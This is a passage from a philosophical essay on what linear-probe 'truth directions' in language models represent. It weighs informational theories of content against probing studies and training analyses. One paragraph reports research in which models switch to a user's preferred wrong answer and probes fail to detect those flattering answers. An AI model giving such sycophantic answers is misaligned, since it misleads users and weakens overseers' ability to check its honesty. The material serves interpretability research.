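of the truths, against 0.90 of the claims that make up the corpus consensus. The figure for truths is an average of the two firing rates, so it can't exceed the higher one. Whenever facts affect the direction only through what most texts assert, a theory that looks for the highest probability of firing will prefer "corpus consensus" to "true".

A real model might combine several texts, or give more weight to careful ones, and so get something right that most texts get wrong. Truth would then affect the direction by a route other than the consensus. But whatever combination of texts had that effect would still be a nearer cause than truth.

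A model also contains even nearer causes. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss a brain region that responds to faces. If its activity depends closely on the presence of a face, it will normally depend even more closely on activity earlier in the visual system, so a theory based on the closest dependence makes the region represent another part of the brain. The dependence is stronger still in a language model, where the activations at layer 14 completely determine those at layer 15. Some pattern at layer 14 therefore produces firing at layer 15 with a probability of 1, and such a theory would select that pattern as the content over "true" or any other claim about the world.

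Only the theory that selects the candidate content with the highest probability given firing passes the distality test. In Roche and Sober's constructed example, the middle link in a causal chain has a probability of 0.676 given firing, compared with 0.637 for the more remote cause and 0.632 for the nearer one. The theory selects the middle link partly because it is common, being present about 25% of the time, compared with about 15% for the nearer cause. But favoring common causes also favors disjunctions, and the theory always ranks "X or Y" above X.

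So none of the eight theories handles both problems, a task Roche and Sober call the hard problem. They also tried hybrids, which either require a content to meet two or more of the conditions or let it qualify by meeting any one of them. There are 120 hybrids of each type, and all 240 fail. When a hybrid requires every condition, failing even one rules out "true", and no theory that can choose "true" over its near causes can also choose it over a disjunction. When one condition is enough, a wrong content can qualify by meeting any of them.

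Using the correlation coefficient instead of the conditions doesn't help. "X" can then score higher than "X or Y", as it does in the case where Y makes the state less likely, but the nearest cause always scores higher than the more remote ones. A theory based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another on average, has the same problem, because a causal chain can lose information at each step but never gain any.

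Roche and Sober found one measure that handles both problems. On this measure, the state represents the candidate C with the highest value of $P(C \mid \text{fires})^2 - P(C)^2$. They don't recommend it, because they see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them, and because the disjunction always scores highest when both X and Y make the state more likely. This happens in our example, where "true" scores 0.44 and "true or widely believed" scores 0.57.

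They compare the search for a better measure to a research programme in biology, which nobody should abandon over a few unsolved problems. The comparison is reasonable, since they have tested only one family of the formulas that could be built from probabilities. But a better formula would still need probabilities, and it is not obvious where these come from for a truth direction.

### Which statements fix the probabilities?

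If the researchers had left out the little-believed truths and the popular falsehoods, and tested the direction only on the 400 popular truths and the 400 little-believed falsehoods, it would have fired on 380 of the truths and 20 of the falsehoods. "True", "widely believed" and "true or widely believed" would then apply to the same 400 statements, so every statistic would be the same for all three.

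| Candidate content | Probability given firing | Probability of firing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Widely believed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| True or widely believed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

No theory based only on these figures can separate the three. The direction represents none of them under a theory that picks the highest score, because they tie, and all of them under a theory that requires only a rise in probability. The direction also looks like a much better truth detector, with a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.70, although the model has not changed.

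Dretske would not have accepted such a tie, because he did not think that a mere coincidence could determine what information a signal carries. Even if all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. To carry information about a property, the signal must depend on it in a lawful way, so that the signal would have been different if the property had been absent. Truth and popularity coincide in the smaller set only because of how the researchers chose the statements. To apply Dretske's test, we would have to know how the direction responds to statements for which truth and popularity differ, and the smaller set contains none.

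The set must therefore include all four kinds of statement, but we still have to choose their proportions. Suppose the direction's firing rates stay at 95%, 60%, 70% and 5%, but the 1,000 statements are now 800 popular truths, 20 little-believed truths, 80 popular falsehoods and 100 little-believed falsehoods. This mix may be closer to everyday conversation than the original set was.

| Candidate content | Probability of firing, original mixture | Probability of firing, new mixture | Rise in probability, original mixture | Rise in probability, new mixture |
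|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.88 | **0.94** | 0.33 | **0.11** |
| Widely believed | **0.90** | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| True or widely believed | 0.85 | 0.92 | **0.36** | 0.09 |

"True" now scores highest on both measures. Little-believed truths, which used to lower its average, have almost disappeared. Popular truths have also raised the overall firing rate to 83%, so a popular falsehood is now less likely than the average statement to activate the direction. The model would respond to every sentence exactly as before, yet on these theories its direction now represents "true" instead of "widely believed" or "true or widely believed". The correlation coefficient is still higher for the disjunction than for "true", at 0.70 against 0.62.

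Artiga and Sebastián object to this kind of dependence using the example of droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that a predator's brain state occurs in 60% of encounters with either insect, and that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. Droneflies then cause most occurrences of the state, but it seems clear that the state represents bees, or something dangerous. Otherwise it would be hard to understand why a predator in that state avoids a harmless insect it could eat. If content depended on the relative numbers of bees and droneflies, they remark, we could change what is in an animal's mind "by simply killing some bees." Rupert was more willing to accept such results, and suggested that a female who responds more reliably to males of another species might represent those males.

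The mixture matters even more for a truth direction than for the predator. The same sentence, processed in the same way, gives the same activation at a given layer, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the direction either fires or doesn't. We get probabilities between 0 and 1 only by choosing a collection of sentences and counting how often the direction fires. A field has a population of bees and droneflies whether or not anyone studies it, but there is no comparable population of statements, and at least three collections have some claim to be the right one.

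The researchers' test set is the least plausible choice, since they could then change what the direction represents by adding statements to the set. The statements users submit to the model are a better choice, but then the direction's content would change with users' interests. Two copies of one model could represent different things because one company uses its copy to answer trivia questions and another to check tax returns. The training text is the strongest candidate because it shaped the direction. This is close to Dretske's own view of where content comes from, but it needs an argument that training is the right sort of process to determine content.

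Other philosophers have built the choice of population into their definitions. As Stegmann explains, Nicholas Shea's version requires a state to make a condition more likely "within some spatio-temporal domain", and for a non-accidental reason. Ruth Millikan also began with correlations that hold only locally, and she required them to be strong enough to have influenced how a creature uses the sign. Because she worried about how to pick the right class of cases, she gave up the idea that natural information exists independently of any user. She came to regard it as an affordance, something an environment offers to a creature with particular abilities.

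Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by reporting a separate firing rate for each of the four kinds of statement, so they don't have to decide how common each kind is. The rates still depend on which statements represent each kind. For popular falsehoods, a set of famous myths that thousands of web pages debunk could easily give a lower rate than a set of errors that hardly anyone has corrected in print.

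## What probes show the direction responds to

No published study seems to have reported how often a truth direction fires on all four kinds of statement. Researchers have tested directions on negations, equations, invented cities, fiction, misspelled sentences and common misconceptions. Each test bears on only some of the candidate contents.

Most of these studies report an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks falsehoods above truths. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can reach 1 on a set of statements even if its direction responds to every one of them.

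Researchers can test a fixed direction on new material or fit a new direction there. A fixed direction's failure on misconceptions tells us something about what that direction responds to, while a new direction's success on them tells us only that the activations contain the information somewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting both results before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

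### Probable text and negation

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset to test whether their probes detected only how probable a text is. It holds 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in the token that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA rated either most likely or 100th most likely. Probes fitted to tell these two groups apart beat chance on some sets of true and false statements but did poorly overall, especially on negations and number comparisons, where probability is a poor guide to truth. Probes fitted on true and false statements did better. This is further evidence that the direction doesn't simply represent probable text, but it leaves the other candidates open.

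Negation caused more trouble. Herrmann and Levinstein found that an earlier type of probe, a small neural network, failed on sentences containing "not", even after they added some negated statements to its training set. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-13B, the direction that separates true from false sentences about cities is roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. The direction for "x is larger than y" points almost the opposite way from the one for "x is smaller than y". The word-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained on "larger than" sentences, had an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than" sentences. The published probes scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe seems to have learned to detect something like "the first number is the bigger one".

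Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. A model might have no truth feature, only features such as the size of a number or the link between a city and its country, each of which correlates with truth on one dataset. It might have a different truth feature for each type of statement. Or it might have a single truth feature, plus other features that correlate with truth in some datasets but not others. They favoured the single feature, partly because probes fitted on statements and their opposites transferred better.

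Later studies suggest that what the direction responds to depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six only in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The structure the probes detect therefore comes from training the model, not from fitting the probe.

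Poulis and colleagues followed the change through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounts for about 38% and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominates.

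The same reversal appears in a much smaller model. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a direction fitted on affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

A direction that handles negation doesn't represent a mere association between "Paris" and "France", but it could still represent "widely believed" or "corpus consensus".

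### Obscure facts and equations

A detector of "widely believed" should do no better than chance when it compares an obscure truth with an obscure falsehood, because few people believe either. Vicidomini ran a similar test on 250 pairs of true and false sentences from CounterFact, where many facts are obscure, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 such facts. Vicidomini took the difference between the activations for the two sentences in each pair and found the axis along which these differences were largest. This axis scored 0.792 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.938 on common facts such as capitals and currencies.

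We would expect the lower score if the direction represents truth and the model doesn't know many of the facts. The score is much harder to explain if the direction represents only "widely believed". However, Vicidomini fitted a new axis on CounterFact, so the result doesn't show that the axis for common facts also responds to obscure ones. The direction could also represent consensus in the training corpus, since the few texts that mention a minor historical figure's mother tongue probably get it right.

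Equations are a better test of corpus consensus because there are millions of possible equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and most have probably never appeared in a training text. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on true equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and on false versions that were wrong by between 1 and 10. At layer 25 of the Llama model, probes fitted on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on sentences about cities, their negations and pairs of such sentences joined by "and". Probes fitted on two-operation equations transferred weakly at first, but they also reached 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether each statement was correct.

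A direction fitted on two-operation equations can't represent "most training texts assert this", because hardly any text asserts those equations. The same direction also separates true from false sentences about cities. This is perhaps the best observational evidence that truth directions respond to more than repetition. The direction could still represent "what a reliable source would say", since a reliable source would get the arithmetic right.

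The evidence is weaker for harder problems. In one task, the model saw a list of five cities and a claim that exactly two were in Germany. A probe fitted on a simpler version with two cities scored 0.57 on this task, while one fitted on the task itself scored 0.82. Even a probe fitted on equations with three operations scored only 0.59 on them when the model was asked whether the equation was correct. These models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, thus had the weakest truth directions on the statements that training texts are least likely to contain. Larger models may do better.

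### Invented and fictional places

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined ordinary true-or-false probes with a statistical method that returns "neither" when it can't assign a single label. The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false.

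A probe fitted to recognise three classes did better. In the best-performing three-way probe, the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how many independent directions the pair amounted to, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two equally important dimensions, and got 1.93. A probe fitted only on true and false statements cannot show this difference. Its direction might represent "true" or "not recognised as false", and in the second case it would be correct to fire on Staakess.

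Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined how much the direction depends on the researcher's labels. Using 16 models and the same three subjects, they fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved another group of statements into the "true" class and refitted the probe on the same activations. Moving invented statements into that class changed the probe's classification of 4.8% of statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines and 40.6% of those about the meanings of words.

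Well-known fiction had much less effect. When Dies and colleagues relabelled statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as true, only about 1% of the verdicts on cities and medicines changed, and fewer than 10% of those on word meanings. So the activations seem to allow a direction for "true or fictional" that agrees almost everywhere with a direction for "true". The labels alone determine which one a researcher finds, which is the disjunction problem with fiction in place of popular falsehoods.

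A direction fitted only on facts about the real world may also respond to truths about fiction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe fitted on any one type scored above 0.95 on new statements of that type and transferred well to the others.

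"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is literally false, so this result fits a direction for "what the relevant texts say" better than one for literal truth. Someone who thinks the direction represents truth could reply that the sentence is short for "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true. The AUROC doesn't settle which reading is right, since the probe could rank claims that are true in the novel above false ones even if its direction fires on neither.

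### Wording, instructions and flattery

A direction that represents the truth of a claim should respond to it the same way however it is worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on statements they had altered without changing the topic. They added typos and stray punctuation, inserted negations, rearranged the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then compared the AUROC with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that sentences with high perplexity contain phrases that are rare in that data.

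In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, and the score fell as the alterations made the text less familiar. The same decline appeared across the models and datasets and was steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Haller and colleagues fitted new probes on each altered set, so the decline isn't just due to probes failing on text they weren't fitted to.

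It is more natural to treat familiar wording as one of Dretske's channel conditions than to conclude that the direction represents "resembles the training text". On this reading, the activation carries information about truth only when the wording is familiar enough. Typos make true and false statements equally unfamiliar, so familiarity can't be what separates them when the spelling is correct. Translation also reduced the score without raising perplexity. How much the score drops also depends on the kind of change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that negation and a change of source broke probes for medical questions, while a change of register, such as a more casual style, left the truth direction largely intact.

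Instructions matter too. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and the direction they then found for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without it. It would be easy to infer that the model has two different truth features. Ying and colleagues showed why the angle between directions is a poor guide. They compared a probe $w_A$ from one type of truth with a probe $w_B$ from another by calculating

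$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations for the test statements vary together. This is the same as the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to those statements. It predicted almost perfectly how well probes transferred, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so two directions can point very different ways and still rank the statements alike. For a theory that ties content to covariation, the scores matter and the angle doesn't.

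Poulis and colleagues also found that, at some layers, probes fitted without the question did much worse on factual statements when the question was present. A direction's responses can therefore depend on what the model has been told to do, and testing only on a plain list of true and false sentences would not reveal this.

Ying and colleagues found a more troubling failure with lies that please the user. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes fitted on the ordinary types of truth scored about 0.55 at telling the two apart, which is close to chance.

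Part of this failure seems to come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. On flattering answers, the probes scored 0.74 in the versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B without post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So post-training can change what we learn about a direction from the same statements, and a content that fits a base model may not fit the assistant built from it.

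Another test separated truth from obedience. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. With these labels, a direction that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked obedience would score near 1. The score was again about 0.55, so the direction tracked neither. *The Truth Was Never Gone* identifies a general cause of such failures. Researchers often fit probes only on cases where a model follows its instructions, and in those cases the true answer is always the one the instructions call for.

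Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all their datasets together, and it scored well on each one. They conclude that a model has some truth directions that apply across subjects and others that apply to only one or a few. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of the narrower ones, partly because only the narrower ones improved the model's answers when added to its activations. If so, the general direction is active when any of several narrower features is present, and its natural content is a disjunction of those features.

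### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is the obvious test for popular falsehoods. Its false answers appear frequently in training data, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false outputs. Marks and Tegmark avoided TruthfulQA's "intentionally misleading" questions.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested a fixed direction on TruthfulQA. They computed it as the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset. For each TruthfulQA question, they picked the candidate answer that scored highest along this direction. They compared this method with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, and with using a direction fitted on 50 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the approximate share of questions each method answered correctly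 in three models.

| Model | Science direction on science questions | Text probability on TruthfulQA | Science direction on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45% | 33% | 42% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 31% | 36% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67% | 39% | 52% | 77% |

The science direction did better than text probability in every model, which again counts against the view that it represents probable text. But it gave a false answer the highest score on most questions in two models and on almost half in the third. In Qwen and Gemma, it did much worse than it had on science questions. We would expect these results if the direction responded partly to popularity.

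Another possible explanation is that small models don't know that a misconception is false. The last column shows that another direction in the same activations picks the true answer about three-quarters of the time, which seems to rule this out, but that direction might respond to style. The true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, for instance that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, while the false answer confidently asserts the myth. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their TruthfulQA direction separates suitably cautious answers from overconfident ones.

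*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues from truthfulness benchmarks. Its instructions require each rewritten myth to contain exactly two negations and one hedge without becoming true, presumably so that a probe can't identify true answers by detecting denials. Until researchers repeat the test on material like this, the high scores in the last column are weak evidence that the model represents which misconceptions are false.

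Armstrong and colleagues also found a direction that responded to the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. They calculated it as the average difference between the activations for a question with its correct answer and for the same question with no answer. This direction was several times more consistent from question to question than the one that compared right and wrong answers. Yet using it to choose answers to science questions gave the right one only 26% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 35% when using text probability.

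Vicidomini's single axis scored 0.638 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, compared with 0.792 on CounterFact alone. A full linear probe, which can use any direction in the activations, scored 0.841 on the mixture and 0.854 on CounterFact alone. The information was therefore still in the activations, but a single axis captured it poorly. This may mean that the axis for obscure facts fails on misconceptions, but mixing any two sufficiently different subjects could have the same effect. Haller and colleagues' probes separated TruthfulQA's true and false answers well above chance before any alteration. But they trained and tested those probes on TruthfulQA itself, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary truth direction responds.

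None of these studies compares popular falsehoods with little-believed falsehoods about the same subjects. Without this comparison, a high score on a misconception could reflect its popularity or merely how plausible it sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closest, although it covers beliefs of the past. It uses 15 characters, ten of them historical people and five typical people of an era. Each character's statements are grouped by whether they are true today and whether the character would have believed them, with 120 statements in each category. The false claims a character would have believed are matched with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's false beliefs include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

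The researchers fitted a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers written in the voice of each character. Afterwards, truths the character would have accepted averaged 0.86, and falsehoods the character would have believed averaged 0.43, up only 0.05 from about 0.38 before training. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, these falsehoods averaged 0.36 after a rise of 0.04. The researchers conclude that this kind of role-play changes what a model writes but has little effect on what it represents as true.

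The earlier score of about 0.38 matters more for the question of content. A perfect detector of truth would have scored these falsehoods near 0. However, the scale's zero point comes from obvious falsehoods such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and a model may be less certain about the aether. The 0.38 average could also come from a mixture of scores near 0 and near 1, in which case the direction would respond to some old falsehoods and not others.

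When the model took on a character, through a prompt or training, scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for matching falsehoods the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters, and for 14 of 15 under a more intensive form of character training. Both sets are false, so we would not expect a direction that responded only to truth to separate them in this way.

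Most modern texts describe the aether as an abandoned idea, so the direction shouldn't fire on it if the direction's content is "true", "widely believed" or "corpus consensus". The result therefore doesn't show that the direction responds to popularity today. It fits better with a content that depends on the supposed speaker, such as "what the writer of this text would accept".

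## Whether training is a learning period in Dretske's sense

Probes show what a direction responds to in a trained model. For Dretske, this doesn't determine the direction's content, because a state means what it came to indicate during learning. A truth direction could therefore respond to many popular falsehoods and still represent truth, if it had already acquired that content during learning. A language model can have such a direction only if its training resembles the kind of learning Dretske described.

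### The learning period and Fodor's fox

Dretske compares learning to mapmaking. Blue ink on a map means there is water at that place, even if there isn't, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. Nobody assigns such roles to neurons, but Dretske thought they could acquire them through learning. To teach a child what a bird is, we show them birds and other things and say which are which. Eventually some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

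The teacher's role is to ensure that only clear examples of birds activate the structure during the lessons, so that it indicates birds in Dretske's strict sense, which requires certainty. The structure then keeps this content, whatever activates it later.

Dretske also considered why a child learns one concept and not another that fits the same examples. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child learning to recognise water meets oxygen atoms each time. He answered that the concept depends on which property causes the child's response, which we can test by showing the child things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust. A child who doesn't respond to rust hasn't learned "contains oxygen". Testing a truth direction on truths that few people believe follows the same logic.

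Fodor called the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He pointed out that people don't stop learning a word and start simply using it at any particular moment, yet Dretske's distinction between truth and error depends on such a moment. He also objected that, on Dretske's account, only learned states could be false, whereas Fodor believed that some of our information is innate. Dretske accepted that we might be born with some concepts, but a learning period can't explain how those get their content.

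Fodor's main objection concerns what would have happened if the training had included other examples. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student learns to produce a state X in response to dogs, finishes the training and immediately sees a fox, which also produces X. If the student had seen the fox just before the training ended, it would have produced X then too. Dretske held that what would cause a state matters as well as what has caused it, so the student seems to have learned "dog or fox" and to have made no mistake about the fox. Dretske's rust test leads to the same conclusion. If ignoring rust shows that the child never learned "contains oxygen", then responding to an aeroplane should show that the child learned "bird or aeroplane".

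Fodor considered replying on Dretske's behalf that the teacher would have corrected a student who took a fox for a dog. But he thought neither he nor Dretske could accept this reply, because content would then depend on what the teacher meant to reward rather than on how the state correlates with the world. The theory was also supposed to explain how anything can have meanings or intentions, so it couldn't assume a teacher who already had them.

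The University of Houston's *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* add that the theory makes error impossible during learning, when we would expect it to be most common. They suggest one could reply that a learner's early mistakes are mismatches between what it does and what would be good for it, not false representations. The same reply would apply to a language model early in training, whose predictions are very inaccurate but whose internal states, on this view, are not yet wrong about anything.

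### Replacing the teacher

Dretske's later work can be read as a search for something that could fill the teacher's role without having intentions. In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, he proposed that a state's meaning depends on its function. Feser (2010) explains this "functional meaning" with Dretske's example of a doorbell. When a faulty bell rings by itself, we still take it to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. People gave the bell its function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs could give functions to parts of living things.

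Dretske's example was a kind of marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets align it with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads it down towards the oxygen-free water it needs. A bar magnet held nearby can steer it into water that kills it. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is. But their function might only be to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, which they did correctly.

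Dretske accepted that nothing determines what the state of so simple a creature represents, but thought that learning could determine this for other creatures. An animal that keeps learning new signs of food will respond to different sights and smells at different times. No fixed list of them matches its state throughout its life, so the only thing the state indicates throughout is food. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that appealing to a meaning that stays constant over time still doesn't make misrepresentation possible.

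At best, the argument shows that a truth direction's content isn't a list of particular sentences, since the sentences that activate the direction change during training. But the corpus stays the same, and everything the model learns about goldfish comes from it, so throughout training the direction could just as well indicate the corpus consensus as the truth.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) links content to the control of behaviour. Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) illustrates the theory with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that indicates that the light is on, and conditioning connects this state to bar pressing. The state comes to control the pressing because of what it indicates, and it thereby acquires the function of indicating it. Food takes the place of a teacher here, so the process does not involve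 a teacher's intentions.

According to the University of Houston notes, Dretske's theory gives content a role in causing behaviour. The light coming on triggers the rat's movement, but what the rat's internal state indicates explains why its brain is wired so that this state leads to that movement. Dretske called this second cause a structuring cause. It lies in the animal's past, so two animals with identical brains could have states with different contents.

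Stich doubts that functions can single out one content. The rat's state indicates both that the light is on and that pressing the bar will produce food, and he sees no way to decide which of these it has the function of indicating.

The University of Houston notes also simplify an objection by the philosopher Robert Cummins. An animal called Buster learns to run away from a stinging worm called a furm, but a harmless model of the worm, called a murm, activates the same state in his brain. Since only furms sting, we want to say that the state came to control his running away because it indicated furms. That explanation fails because the state also responds to murms, so it never indicated furms.

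### How training can produce a truth direction

To compare training with these theories, we need to know why a model would develop a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that it helps the model predict what comes next, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in ordinary text, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that keeps track of whether a text has been true so far can predict the rest better. The paper tests this explanation in a model small enough to analyze in detail.

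The researchers looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each event was. Of the 71,274 event mentions labelled "certain", 2.09% were certainly false. The probability that two mentions from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if false mentions were scattered at random. So one false mention raises the chance that another mention in the article is false from about 2% to about 4%.

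However, this labelling scheme counts an event as certainly false when the text presents it as not having happened. It would label the merger in "The two companies did not merge" as certainly false, even though the sentence may be accurate. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is only indirect evidence that false claims do.

The researchers then built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise the program that writes the texts picks both at random. A model should predict "British" after "France, Paris, Churchill", but it can only guess after "France, Oslo, Churchill".

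We can calculate how much a model gains by using this clue. Training reduces the model's loss, which measures how improbable it found the token that actually came next. Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of attributes. A model that knows the facts and uses the clue has no loss on the last token of a true text, and a loss of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ on that of a false one, for an average of $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$. A model that ignores the clue has to hedge every time. When there are many attributes, its extra loss approaches

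$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is largest, at 1 bit, when half of the texts are true. In the researchers' main setting, 99% of the texts are true and there are 512 attributes. Using the clue then reduces the loss on the last token from about 0.17 bits to 0.09. So it nearly halves the loss, even though only one text in a hundred is false.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network used in language models, on these texts in batches of 128, and it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a high probability almost every time, even in false texts, where that attribute was unlikely to appear. Only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, could a linear probe separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model began giving the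 correct attribute a lower probability in false texts. The separation took longer to appear when fewer texts were false, but it still appeared with one false text in a thousand. It never appeared when all the texts were true.

The researchers also worked out how the model detects truth. When it reaches "Churchill", attention combines the vectors for the two earlier tokens. "France" contributes the attribute the model has memorised for it, "Paris", and the attribute in the text is subtracted from this. If the attribute in the text is "Paris", the two nearly cancel, but if it is "Oslo", the combined vector is longer. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, so its prediction about Churchill stands out more when there is little else in the vector. The model therefore predicts more confidently after a true statement than after a false one, and a probe can detect the difference.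 The direction registers whether the attribute in the text matches the one in memory.

Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on English sentences, learned in the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when a fact followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

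The two phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers have published copies saved during training. The table shows how often the model completed facts correctly and how accurately a probe classified the preceding sentences as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
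| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both figures rose gradually and together. The researchers found no sign that rescaling produced the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

### When the usual claim is false

In the artificial language, a subject's correct attribute is also the one that most often follows it, and the researchers say they identify truth with the frequent attribute. Suppose one subject is the memory of goldfish, and we make "seconds" its standard attribute instead of "months". The model memorises "seconds" as readily as it memorised "Paris". When it later reads that goldfish remember for seconds, the text matches what it memorised and the direction activates. When it reads "months", the mismatch makes it less confident about whatever comes next. The training texts would have the same structure either way, so the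 direction represents the usual claim as well as it ever represented the true one.

Real text is more complicated, because the same falsehoods recur, and the claims that appear with them can be more or less reliable. Suppose that 100 texts say how long goldfish remember things and then make a second claim about something else. Seventy say "seconds" and 30 say "months". The second claim is the usual one in 27 of the "months" texts but in only 42 of the "seconds" texts. A model that treats "months" as the better sign can therefore predict more accurately whether the second claim will be the usual one, which lowers its loss by an average of about 0.07 bits per text. Training would then push the direction towards firing on "months", although most texts say "seconds".

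So the clustering of true statements can teach a model to go against the majority. But the direction would then track the claims that appear in otherwise dependable texts, which is closer to "what a reliable source would say" than to "true". This learning also depends on careful writers avoiding the falsehood. Before 1956, even the most reliable texts gave the wrong number of human chromosomes, so a model trained only on text from that period would learn a direction that activates on the false claim.

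### Comparing the child and the model

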